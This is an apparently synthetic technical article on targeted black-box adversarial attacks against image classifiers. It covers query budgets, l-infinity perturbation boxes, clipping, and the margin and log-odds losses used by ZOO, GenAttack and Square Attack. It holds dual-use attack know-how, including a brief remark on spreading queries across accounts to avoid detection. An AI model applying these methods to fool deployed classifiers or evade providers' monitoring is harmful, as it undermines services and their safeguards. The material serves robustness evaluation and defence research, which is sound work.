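# Targeted Black-Box Adversarial Examples as Derivative-Free Optimisation

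## Targeted attacks on a classifier that can only be queried

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes) mislabel it. The change to an image is often too small for a person to see, yet it can make the classifier label a cat as a truck. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces these attacks to work published in 1988, and to 2004, when two teams demonstrated them against spam filters. In 2013 researchers showed that they also work on deep neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition today.

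An attack is targeted if the attacker decides beforehand which wrong answer the classifier must give, such as "truck". It is a black-box attack if the attacker cannot look inside the network and can only send it images and read what comes back. A targeted black-box attack is therefore a search for a tiny change to one picture that produces the chosen answer, using only the network's answers to earlier attempts.

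### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image x as a list of n numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel. Each number lies between a minimum l and a maximum u, such as 0 and 255, or 0 and 1 after rescaling. Nearly all the experiments use two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and its images are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so n is 3,072. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger images; for a network that takes them at 299 by 299 pixels, n is 268,203.

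The network turns these n numbers into K new ones, one per class. These are the logits, z₁ to z_K. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and on its own it means little; what matters is how it compares with the others. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the K values sum to one. The classifier's label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit. The formula does not guarantee that these probabilities match the network's accuracy, so a network that gives 0.7 to its answers may not be right 70% of the time.

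Suppose a network has three classes and receives a photograph of a cat, and then a copy of the photograph to which an attacker has added a small perturbation η:

| Class | Logit, original | Probability, original | Logit, altered copy | Probability, altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 0.705 | 1.4 | 0.422 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 0.259 | 1.6 | 0.515 |
| Truck | −1.0 | 0.035 | −0.5 | 0.063 |

For the original, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 10.48, so the cat's probability is 7.39 / 10.48 = 0.705. In the altered copy, the dog's probability is higher than the cat's, so the label is now wrong. That is enough for an attacker who wanted any mistake, but one who wanted "truck" has to continue. The truck's probability has nearly doubled, and the attacker can see this increase in the scores.

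### Any wrong class, or one in particular

An untargeted attack on an image x with correct class y succeeds if the classifier gives x + η any label other than y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the label is t, a different class that the attacker chose in advance. In both cases the perturbation η must stay small, which here means that no pixel value may change by more than a budget ε. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, their review of 164 black-box attacks, that experiments normally start from images the classifier gets right. Otherwise, errors the classifier already made would be credited to the attack.

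Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, but not vice versa. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) therefore call the targeted task strictly harder in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, and they count a run that ends in a wrong class other than the target as a failure.

How much harder a targeted attack is depends a good deal on the number of classes. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, took 5,000 correctly classified images from each of three collections and gave each image a random target class. They then moved every pixel value up or down by the same amount, using a pattern derived from an unrelated image outside the target class, and tried 200 step sizes along this path. The path reached the target class 21.5% of the time with 10 classes, 3.6% with 100, and 0.5% with ImageNet's 1,000. These runs had no limit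 ε, so many points on the path would look nothing like the starting image, and the figures measure only how often a blind direction reaches the target class at all. The image sizes and one of the networks also differed, so the number of classes may not account for the whole drop. When the pattern came from an image of the target class instead, the ImageNet figure rose to 10.1%. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, attribute the difficulty to narrow decision regions, where a decision region is the set of inputs to which the classifier gives a particular label.

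An experiment in *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) suggests that targeted attacks are harder mainly when the attacker can't choose the target. It tested SimBA and a variant of Square Attack, which both try small changes and keep the ones that help, on an ImageNet network. Without a target, SimBA fooled the network on 43% of images and Square Attack on 81%. Aimed at a random wrong class, they fell to 14% and 53%, and even these figures seem too high, because the runs apparently stopped at any misclassification, not only the chosen one. But when the attacks first ran briefly without a target and then aimed at whichever wrong class scored highest, success rose to 70% and 94%. An image that already resembles another class is easier to push towards it. Evaluations of targeted attacks usually draw t at random, so they mostly test the harder case.

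### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the network, including its architecture and its weights (the numbers set by training). They can compute the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower a given output, and use it to decide how to alter the image. Black-box attackers cannot compute the gradient, and they differ in how much of the output they can see.

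A black-box classifier gives an attacker the most information when it returns a score for every class. NIST calls attacks that use these scores score-based. The scores may be logits or probabilities. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) allow for either in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, while Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) assume in *GenAttack* that the attacker sees the probabilities but never the logits. Some classifiers return scores for only the top few classes. This is a particular problem for targeted attacks, because the target class usually starts well down the list and its score is missing. The classifiers that reveal the least return only a label, as with a photo application that tags pictures. Attacks on these are called decision-based or hard-label.

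Ilyas and colleagues attacked the same ImageNet network at three levels of access, with random targets and ε at 5% of the pixel range. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries with access to all the scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million with only the top label. These methods are from 2018 and later ones need far fewer queries, but the gap remains. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes powerful score-based attacks as needing dozens of queries and decision-based ones as needing thousands.

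Commercial services generally do not return every score. Suya and colleagues consider it usual for a service to return only the top few, and they found only one attack in their survey that was designed for this setting. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google's image-labelling service, it returned at most ten classes, with scores that did not sum to one. Full scores are more plausible where there are few classes, or where the model runs in encrypted form on the attacker's own machine. Researchers therefore assume score-based access partly for convenience. It also gives the attacker's problem its cleanest mathematical form, and a model's owner can always provide full scores when testing the model.

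### Why queries are the cost that counts

A query is one submission of an input to the classifier, and the query budget is the number of queries the attacker may make for one image. The budget is part of the task's definition. In *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), an attack fails if it exhausts its budget without finding an adversarial example. *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020) allowed 3,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and 15,000 on ImageNet. A method's success rate is the share of attempted image and target pairs for which it finds an adversarial example within the budget, so the rate means little unless the budget is also given. NIST describes reducing the number of queries as the primary challenge in black-box attacks.

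Money is the most obvious reason to limit queries, though perhaps not the strongest. Ilyas and colleagues calculated that a million queries to a commercial image filter would cost $2,400 at the prices of the time, and earlier methods needed queries on that scale. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists label detection at $1.50 per thousand images after the first thousand each month. At that rate, one altered picture would cost about $73 if it took 49,624 queries and about $4,050 if it took 2.7 million.

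Queries also take time. An attacker cannot send them all at once, because later queries depend on the answers to earlier ones, and services limit how fast customers can send them. At ten queries a second, 11,550 queries take about 20 minutes and 2.7 million take a little over three days.

Detection probably matters more than either. An attack sends long runs of nearly identical pictures, which a provider can look for. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, built a detector that also checks whether the scores in such a run depend on one another over time, as they do when an attacker uses them to choose the next query. Its detection rate reached 100% against four well-known attacks, with false alarms on at most 6% of innocent traffic. The provider can then ban the account or investigate. Attackers can try to avoid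 detection, for example by spreading the queries over several accounts, but these methods work better when there are fewer queries to hide.

Counting all queries equally is a simplification. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that in a system built to catch malicious content, a query that triggers the filter may lead to rate limits, blocklisting or human review, while a query that passes has almost no consequences. Even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders. Most comparisons of attack methods ignore this difference and report only the total number of queries.

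### The problem, and who solves it

The attack can be written as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses the perturbation η that minimises a loss L. This loss falls as the target class t gains on the others. No pixel value may change by more than ε or leave the range from l to u. The attacker can learn about L only by querying the classifier, and each query gives the value of L at one point.

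Criminals seem to have little use for these attacks so far. NIST recounts a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. The people who do use optimisation are mostly researchers and defenders measuring robustness, which is how well a classifier keeps giving the right answer when someone tries to mislead it.

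Papers on these attacks most often test them against adversarial training. In this defence, the developer repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current network and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. NIST counts it among the few defences that have held up, and using stronger attacks during training makes the network more resistant. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, because every round includes a round of attacks, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It also protects the network only partially. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that classify 82% to 94% of clean images correctly, but only 27% to 64% under a standard battery of attacks that may shift each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

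A figure like 64% is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Finding an adversarial example proves that one exists for that image, but a failed search may mean either that none exists or that the search was poor. Many defences looked sound until someone attacked them properly. Alzantot and colleagues cite an analysis of nine defences from a single conference in 2018, seven of which owed their apparent strength to gradients that were missing, misleading or unusable. A white-box attack that relies on the gradient can fail against such a network even when adversarial examples are plentiful, so even an evaluator who can read every weight has a reason to run attacks that use only output values. One such attack is not enough, because Ughi and colleagues found that the method with the highest success rate against undefended networks was no longer the best after adversarial training. They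 recommend testing any defence with as wide a range of methods as possible.

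## How far each pixel may move

In full, the attacker's problem is to choose the perturbation η that solves

minimise L(x, η)
subject to |ηⱼ| ≤ ε and l ≤ xⱼ + ηⱼ ≤ u, for every j from 1 to n

Here j indexes the pixel values, and the exact form of the loss L comes later. The first constraint is the budget, ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε, where the l-infinity norm ‖η‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, up or down. The second constraint keeps every pixel between black and white, so that the result is still an image.

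### The interval for one pixel

The budget keeps ηⱼ between −ε and ε. Subtracting xⱼ from every part of the second constraint gives l − xⱼ ≤ ηⱼ ≤ u − xⱼ. Both must hold, so the higher of the two lower limits applies, and the lower of the two upper limits:

max(−ε, l − xⱼ) ≤ ηⱼ ≤ min(ε, u − xⱼ)

The original pixel is itself valid, so l − xⱼ is never above zero and u − xⱼ is never below it. The interval therefore always contains zero, which means leaving the pixel alone. With ε = 0.05 and a range from 0 to 1, three pixels come out like this:

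| Original value | Lower limit on the change | Upper limit on the change | New value lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | max(−0.05, −0.02) = −0.02 | min(0.05, 0.98) = 0.05 | 0.00 and 0.07 |
| 0.50 | max(−0.05, −0.50) = −0.05 | min(0.05, 0.50) = 0.05 | 0.45 and 0.55 |
| 0.98 | max(−0.05, −0.98) = −0.05 | min(0.05, 0.02) = 0.02 | 0.93 and 1.00 |

The middle pixel can move by its full allowance in both directions, but the ends of the pixel range limit how far the dark pixel can decrease and the bright pixel can increase. If the image had only these three pixels, the permitted perturbations would fill a rectangular block with sides of 0.07, 0.10 and 0.07. For a real image, the block has n dimensions and is called the feasible box.

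### Budgets in grey levels

Image files normally store a pixel value as a whole number of grey levels, from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004, so multiplying ε by 255 converts it to grey levels. The common budget of 0.05 is 12.75 levels. Alzantot and colleagues mention a 2017 competition that allowed between 4 and 16 levels, or about 0.02 to 0.06.

An image file cannot store a change of 12.75 levels, but most attacks ignore this and treat pixel values as continuous. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, round every pixel to the nearest level at the end. If this weakens the adversarial example, which it can do slightly, they correct it by adjusting one pixel at a time. They note that rounding rarely matters when pixels may move by 10% of the range, but does matter for much smaller changes. Rounding can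 also exceed a hard budget of 0.05, because 12.75 levels rounds up to 13, which is 0.051 of the range. Rounding towards the original pixel value avoids this.

Ughi and colleagues subtract 1/2 from every pixel, so their scale runs from −1/2 to 1/2. The range still has length one, so ε = 0.1 still means 10% of it, and budgets are directly comparable with those on the scale from 0 to 1. The pixel at 0.02 moves to −0.48, which is still 0.02 above the lower end of the range. On a scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as long, the same allowance would need an ε twice as large.

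### What follows from the box

Each pixel's limits depend only on its own starting value. An attacker can move one pixel to the end of its interval without reducing how far the others can move, and can change a few pixels at a time while the rest stay fixed. Under a limit on Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), moving one pixel further would leave less room to move the others. However, the effect of one pixel on the loss still depends on the values of the others.

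Solvers often propose a step that leaves the box. The standard repair is projection, which replaces the proposed point with the nearest permitted one. In a box, projection amounts to clipping each pixel separately, because squared distance is a sum with one term per pixel, and the term for a pixel outside its interval is smallest when that pixel moves to the nearer end. If a solver proposes adding 0.09 to the pixel at 0.98, clipping reduces this to 0.02. Ilyas and colleagues write the projection as clipping the new image to between x − ε and x + ε. Also clipping to the valid range, in either order, gives the same result as clipping once to the overlap of the two intervals.

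Carlini and Wagner warn that clipping can disrupt gradient methods with momentum, which reuse information from earlier steps, because it changes the point from which the next step starts. They prefer to write each new pixel value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, where w can be any number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays between 0 and 1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tried this in *ZOO*, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from small differences in the loss. It sped up the attack on CIFAR-10 but failed on MNIST, whose handwritten digits have many pixels close to pure black or white. The tanh curve is almost flat there, which made the differences in the loss too small to compute accurately, so the team went back to clipping for MNIST.

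A corner of the box is a point at which every pixel sits at one end of its interval. Since each interval has two ends, the box has 2ⁿ corners, which is eight for the three-pixel image and a 925-digit number for a CIFAR-10 image. At a corner, most pixels have usually moved by exactly ε, but those that started near 0 or 1 may have moved less. For example, the pixel at 0.98 changes by either −0.05 or +0.02. Some of the most effective attacks search only the corners.

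The box may not contain an adversarial example, because even where the loss is lowest, the classifier may give another class a higher score. The box for a larger budget contains the box for a smaller one, so each image and target has a threshold below which no solver can succeed, however many queries it makes. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the best method in the comparison by Ughi and colleagues succeeded in 97% of attacks within 1,000 queries at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.005, little more than one grey level, it succeeded in 20% within 3,000 queries. These rates do not show how many of the failed attacks were impossible.

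### The older form, with a penalty instead of a budget

Earlier attacks had no ε. They looked for the smallest change that would work, which means minimising the distance from the original image on condition that the classifier outputs t. Optimisation algorithms cope badly with that condition, so Carlini and Wagner moved it into the quantity they were minimising:

minimise ‖η‖₂² + c · f(x + η), with every new pixel value between 0 and 1

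The first term is the squared Euclidean distance. The second contains a loss f, which is positive until the attack succeeds, and a constant c, which weights the loss relative to the distance. Chen and colleagues used this form in ZOO but changed the loss to depend only on the classifier's output probabilities.

The constant c is hard to choose. If it is too small, the best solution leaves the picture almost unchanged and the attack fails, while too large a value distorts the picture more than is needed to reach the target class. When Carlini and Wagner tried a range of values on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1; above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes. They therefore ran the attack with 20 settings of c, for 10,000 steps each, to find a good value. With white-box access this took only computing time, but in a black-box attack every trial of c uses up queries.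 Chen and colleagues tried up to nine values on small images, but on ImageNet they found even nine too many and fixed c at 10.

A hard budget removes the need for c. The attacker gains nothing by changing the image less than the budget allows, so the run can stop the first time the classifier outputs t. With a penalty, there is reason to continue, because a smaller change might also work. In one deliberately hard test, Chen and colleagues altered a photograph of a bagel until the network labelled it a grand piano. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, then ran to iteration 20,000 to shrink the change. Each iteration tested 128 pixel values at two queries apiece, so the iterations after the first success took about 1.2 million queries.

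A budget also has drawbacks. A penalised attack estimates how close the nearest adversarial example is, whereas a budgeted attack shows only whether it succeeds at a single ε, so researchers have to repeat it at several budgets to get a fuller picture. The two kinds are also hard to compare. Alzantot and colleagues set GenAttack's budgets to match the average l-infinity change in ZOO's successful examples. That probably favours GenAttack a little, because ZOO penalised the Euclidean distance rather than the largest single change.

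Penalising the l-infinity norm directly works poorly because, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out, only the largest change counts towards the penalty. If one pixel has moved by 0.050 and a thousand others by 0.049, the penalty acts only on the first. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every pixel by the amount its change exceeds a threshold, as *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes. This is close to a budget, except that a pixel can still exceed the threshold if the gain outweighs the penalty.

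The hard l-infinity limit on the perturbation came from white-box attacks, in particular the fast gradient sign method of 2014, which uses the gradient to decide whether to move each pixel up or down by ε. For targeted attacks that use only scores, the limit goes back at least to *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), in which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues capped the change at 0.05 and ran each attack until it succeeded or reached a million queries. GenAttack adopted a hard limit the following year. Ughi, Abrol and Tanner took their constraints from GenAttack, but in *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (2020) they credit ZOO with first proposing the setting with an l-infinity limit, and their later comparison of methods also says that it follows ZOO here. ZOO has no ε and instead minimises a sum that includes squared Euclidean distance.

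### Small changes and visible ones

The usual justification for a small ε is that nobody would notice the change, and this is true of the smallest budgets. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network misclassify images by altering only the last bit of each pixel value, a change of one grey level, which is impossible to see. A change of twelve levels is less certain to go unnoticed, and some budgets are much larger. Alzantot and colleagues describe their adversarial examples as visually imperceptible, but their budget for MNIST is 0.3, or 76 grey levels, which ought to produce dark grey specks that are easy to see on the black background.

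A stricter ε would not fully solve this, because the l-infinity norm measures only the largest change. It is 0.05 whether one pixel value in an ImageNet picture has moved by that much or all 268,203 have, although the Euclidean distance is 518 times greater if all have. The norm also does not depend on where the changes are or what pattern they form. Blocks that are alternately 12 levels lighter and darker would probably stand out more in a clear sky than in foliage. The norm can also overstate how visible a change is, since turning a single black pixel white gives the largest possible norm but might go unnoticed.

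Real attacks can also differ much more on one measure than on the other. Alzantot and colleagues list results for AutoZOOM, another black-box attack, whose largest pixel change was 15 times GenAttack's while its Euclidean distance was only about 3.5 times as great. Switching to Euclidean distance would not solve the problem either. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric perfectly measures similarity as people see it, and Chen and colleagues call the choice of metric an open question.

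The l-infinity norm can still be defended, with ε treated as a convention. Anyone can compute the norm exactly without asking people to look at pictures, and two attacks with the same ε on the same image search the same box. That is most of what a researcher needs to compare attacks or measure robustness. If a photograph still plainly shows a cat after its pixels have moved by up to 12 levels, a classifier that labels it a truck has made a mistake, whether or not a person could spot the noise.

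This is a good defence of ε as a unit of measurement, but it is little help in judging what changes real attackers can make without being caught, since they don't have to stay within ε. Most of the phishing images that NIST describes, which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred, would lie far outside a budget of 12 grey levels.

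## What the loss measures and why it uses logarithms

The attacker uses the loss L to decide which of two perturbations in the feasible box is better. They compute L from the classifier's scores because these change with almost every query, while the label usually stays the same until just before the attack succeeds. Papers on targeted attacks mainly use three losses: a gap between logits, a gap between log-probabilities, and a version that sums over all the non-target classes.

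### The hinge on logits

Carlini and Wagner wanted a loss that is zero or less when the classifier outputs t, and positive otherwise. They tried seven formulas and found this one the most effective:

f = max(0, G), where G = max(zᵢ : i ≠ t) − zₜ

G is the strongest non-target logit minus the target's logit. The cat photograph from the earlier example had logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck. If truck is the target, G is 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0. In the altered copy, dog leads with 1.6 and truck has risen to −0.5, so G is 2.1. The loss has fallen by 0.9, although the label is still not "truck".

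This loss is called a hinge because its graph slopes down to zero and then stays flat. The flat part is useful when the attacker also penalises distance, since once the attack succeeds, only the distance is left to reduce. A more general version replaces the zero with −κ, so the loss keeps falling until the target leads by κ. Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero when attacking a network directly, and suggested larger values for adversarial examples meant to fool a second network as well. Under a hard budget, the run ends before the flat part matters, so the attacker can just minimise G.

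### Recovering the gap from probabilities

ZOO's attacker sees probabilities but no logits, so Chen and colleagues replaced each logit with the logarithm of the matching probability:

f = max(−κ, M), where M = max(log pᵢ : i ≠ t) − log pₜ

They present this as a new loss inspired by the original, but the two are in fact equal. Softmax computes pᵢ as exp(zᵢ)/S, where S is the sum of all K exponentials, so log pᵢ = zᵢ − log S. (All logarithms here are natural.) S is the same for every class and cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

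log pᵢ − log pₜ = zᵢ − zₜ

In the cat photograph, the cat's probability is about 20 times the truck's, and log 20 is 3.0, the same gap as before. The attacker cannot work out the individual logits, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the label and the loss depend only on the differences between logits. Unrounded softmax probabilities are therefore enough to compute a margin loss, although Tariolle and Yger write that it requires the actual logits at every iteration.

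The log margin M is negative when the target has the highest score, zero when it ties for first place, and positive otherwise. This holds only if the maximum covers every non-target class. *Dashed Line Defense*, which is about untargeted attacks, notes that a targeted attacker would use a fixed target in its margin formula. The formula then compares only the original class with the target. Suppose the original class is cat, the target is truck, and the probabilities are 0.20 for cat, 0.30 for truck and 0.50 for dog. The margin is log(0.20/0.30) = −0.41, which looks like a success, but the model labels the image "dog".

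### The sum over the other classes

GenAttack uses a sum where the other two losses have a maximum. Alzantot and colleagues define a fitness to be maximised, and its negative is the log-odds loss:

L = log(sum of pᵢ over i ≠ t) − log pₜ

Ughi, Abrol and Tanner use this loss in both of their 2020 papers. In the one that introduced their model-based attack, they say that Carlini and Wagner, ZOO and GenAttack all found it the most effective, and in the later comparison they cite the same three works for it. Of the three, only GenAttack sums the scores of the other classes. Carlini and Wagner tested seven formulas, none with this sum, so their experiments cannot show that this loss is best. Both 2020 papers describe the scores in the formula as the network's output before classification, which could mean logits. The scores must be probabilities, because a logit can be negative and a negative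 number has no real logarithm.

The formula becomes much simpler once we use the fact that the probabilities sum to one. The non-target classes together have probability 1 − pₜ, so

L = log((1 − pₜ) / pₜ)

L is the logarithm of the odds against the target, so an attacker can compute it from the target's score alone, whereas M also requires the score of the strongest rival. L is zero when pₜ is 0.5, 2.20 when pₜ is 0.1, and 6.91 when pₜ is 0.001.

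L can also be written in terms of logits. Every probability in the original formula contains the same factor 1/S, which cancels and leaves

L = log(sum of exp(zᵢ) over i ≠ t) − zₜ

The first term is called a log-sum-exp. The exponential magnifies differences between the logits, so the largest logit dominates the sum and the result is usually close to it. This makes L a smoothed version of the log margin. For the cat photograph, L is log(7.39 + 2.72) + 1.0 = 3.31, compared with 3.0 for M.

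### How far the two can differ

Let m be the largest non-target probability. The K − 1 non-target probabilities add up to at least m and at most (K − 1)m. Taking logarithms and subtracting log pₜ gives

M ≤ L ≤ M + log(K − 1)

L and M differ by at most 2.20 with ten classes and 6.91 with 1,000. The difference is largest when all the non-target classes are equally likely. It is close to zero when one non-target class has nearly all the probability not given to the target, as at the start of many attacks. For example, if a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, L and M differ by no more than 0.01, and the difference grows only after the attack has reduced the cat's lead over the other classes.

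A negative L guarantees success, because pₜ is then above one half, so no other class can match it and M is negative too. But an attack can also succeed while L is positive. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first class is the target. The target has the highest score and M is log(0.35/0.40) = −0.134, but L is log(0.60/0.40) = 0.405. With 1,000 classes, the target can win with a probability barely above 0.001, when L is almost 6.91, and can lose with a probability just under 0.5, when L is slightly above zero.

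The value of L is therefore a poor stopping rule, because an attacker who waited for it to turn negative would waste queries on an image that the model already classified as the target. GenAttack avoids this by checking the label of its best candidate in every generation.

### What the logarithm changes

A randomly chosen target often starts with a tiny probability. If an attacker finds a change that raises pₜ from 0.000001 to 0.00001, the probability increases by only 0.000009, but L falls from 13.82 to 11.51. Each further tenfold rise in pₜ lowers L by the same amount, about 2.3. If the attacker measured progress by pₜ itself, the first few tenfold rises would look like almost no progress, and nearly all the apparent progress would come at the end.

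An experiment by Carlini and Wagner suggests that a logarithmic scale matches a network's response more closely than raw probability does. They moved in a straight line from an original image to an adversarial example and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. As the image changes at a steady rate, the target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends.

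The slopes of the losses show the same thing. If zₜ rises while the other logits stay fixed, pₜ rises at the rate pₜ(1 − pₜ), and the chain rule then gives the slope of each loss:

| Loss | Slope with respect to zₜ | At pₜ = 0.000001 | At pₜ = 0.5 | At pₜ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −pₜ | −pₜ(1 − pₜ) | −0.000001 | −0.25 | −0.000001 |
| −log pₜ | −(1 − pₜ) | −0.999999 | −0.50 | −0.000001 |
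| L | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The middle row is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, with the target class in place of the correct one. It differs from L by log(1 − pₜ), which is about −0.01 when pₜ is 0.01 and −0.69 when pₜ is 0.5. So cross-entropy and L are almost the same for most of a targeted attack. They behave very differently as pₜ approaches one, but by then the attack has succeeded.

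All three losses depend on the image only through pₜ, so their gradients with respect to the pixels point in the same direction and differ only in length. An attacker who knew the true gradient and used only its signs to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel would change the image in the same way with any of the three. The length matters when it sets the step size or when the attacker has to balance the loss against another objective.

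Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses shows how much the logarithm can matter. Two of their seven formulas apply the same hinge, one to logits and the other to plain probabilities. Gaps between logits equal gaps between log-probabilities, so comparing the two formulas in effect tests the hinge with and without the logarithm. With the tanh substitution and random targets, the logit version succeeded in all of 1,000 MNIST attacks and the probability version in 44%. With the hardest target for each image, the success rates were 100% and 18%.

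They explain why some losses do badly in terms of the constant c in the penalised form of the attack. A first step is worth taking only if c times the slope of the loss exceeds the added distance. For one loss, they measured an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the attack is therefore about half a million times too large by the end, and the attack almost ignores the distance. A hard budget avoids this problem, but a method whose steps are proportional to the slope would still barely move at first.

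The poor result for cross-entropy in the same comparison is weak evidence against −log pₜ. Cross-entropy ranked as the worst loss overall, but another formula based on the logarithm of the target's probability did nearly as well as the logit hinge, with an average Euclidean distance of 3.58 against 3.47. Both formulas are wrong as printed. Minimising the first would push the image away from the target, and the second takes the logarithm of 2pₜ − 2, which is never positive. The obvious corrections make both equal to −log pₜ plus a constant, which doesn't affect gradient descent, so the two should have performed alike. In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”* (2022), Carlini admits that two equations in the list are wrong and suggests that this may be why other losses worked better.

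Chen and colleagues call the logarithm essential to their attack, for a different reason. A well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, and the logarithm reduces this dominance without changing the order of the classes. It does so by undoing the exponential in softmax that made the output lopsided. Alzantot and colleagues add that logarithms helped them avoid numerical instability. But if a service rounds a tiny target probability to zero, the loss becomes infinite.

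Other studies have found that cross-entropy works badly, but mostly in untargeted attacks. There, the attacker tries to increase −log p for the correct class, whose probability usually starts close to one, where cross-entropy is almost flat. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes a white-box attack with cross-entropy that failed to fool one network on some images, even after extensive tuning. The budget was the entire pixel range, so the attacker could have replaced each picture with any other, and the failures must have come from the search. The researchers switched to a margin between logits.

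*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines how floating-point errors, caused by storing numbers with limited precision, affect cross-entropy gradients. A loss designed to reduce these errors outperformed cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner loss and another loss based on logit gaps. These are good reasons to be wary of cross-entropy in untargeted attacks, but in a targeted attack pₜ usually starts near zero, where cross-entropy is steepest.

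### Whether the sum pushes the other classes down

The sum of the other classes' probabilities contains no information that pₜ does not. The probabilities add up to one, so the other classes together lose whatever the target gains, and the candidate with the higher pₜ always has the lower L. Alzantot and colleagues considered using the target's score alone as the fitness, but they say they included the sum because it proved more efficient to encourage a fall in the other classes' probabilities as well.

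The log margin can put candidates in a different order, as these three show:

| Candidate | Target | Second class | Third class | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.754 | 0.061 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.405 | −0.134 |

B and C have the same L, although C is a successful attack and B is far from succeeding. A is very close to success but has the worst L of the three. L measures only the total probability of the non-target classes, so improving L does not specifically lower the probability of the strongest one.

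*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an untargeted example of the same problem. In one output, the probability is spread almost evenly over many classes and the correct class is barely ahead. In another, a wrong class has slightly more than half the probability and the correct class has slightly less than half. Only the second is an adversarial example, but an attacker maximising cross-entropy would choose the first because its cross-entropy is higher.

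Some solvers only check whether a new candidate has a lower loss than the current one. With these solvers, the attacker would send exactly the same queries using −pₜ, −log pₜ or L, given the same random choices and ignoring rounding. Switching to M could change the run. This equivalence depends on the scores summing to one. Google's image-labelling service returned scores that did not, and with scores like those, using L instead of −pₜ or −log pₜ could make a real difference.

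GenAttack uses the size of each candidate's fitness as well as the ranking. It chooses parents for the next generation with probabilities proportional to exp(−L/τ), where τ is the temperature. If τ is 1, this is proportional to pₜ/(1 − pₜ), so a candidate with pₜ = 0.00001 is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one with pₜ = 0.000001. Using −log pₜ in place of L would change this ratio by less than a thousandth of a percent. With plain pₜ as the fitness, the two candidates would be almost equally likely to be chosen, and selection would be close to uniformly random. Alzantot and colleagues were probably right that their fitness works better than the raw score, but when pₜ is this small, the benefit comes from the logarithm and hardly at all from the sum.

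The sign of the fitness also affects how GenAttack combines two parents. The published rule takes each pixel value from the first parent with a probability equal to that parent's fitness divided by the sum of both fitnesses. Fitness is negative whenever pₜ is below one half, so the better of two such parents supplies fewer pixel values on average. In the example, the fitnesses are −11.51 and −13.82, and the better parent would supply about 45% of the pixel values.

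### Choosing a loss when the target is fixed

The more important choice is between the log margin and any of the losses that rank candidates by pₜ. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use both. Their attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change only if the loss falls. For untargeted attacks they minimise the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival. They tried the corresponding margin for targeted attacks, but found that it used queries less efficiently, and changed to

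−zₜ + log(sum of exp(zᵢ) over all i)

This is the cross-entropy loss −log pₜ again. Its sum includes the target, so its value differs from L, but both losses rank inputs in the same order, and Square Attack would behave identically with either. Andriushchenko and colleagues say the loss works better because it involves the scores of all the classes. For an attack that only compares values, the relevant difference is that with this loss it accepts a change if and only if pₜ rises.

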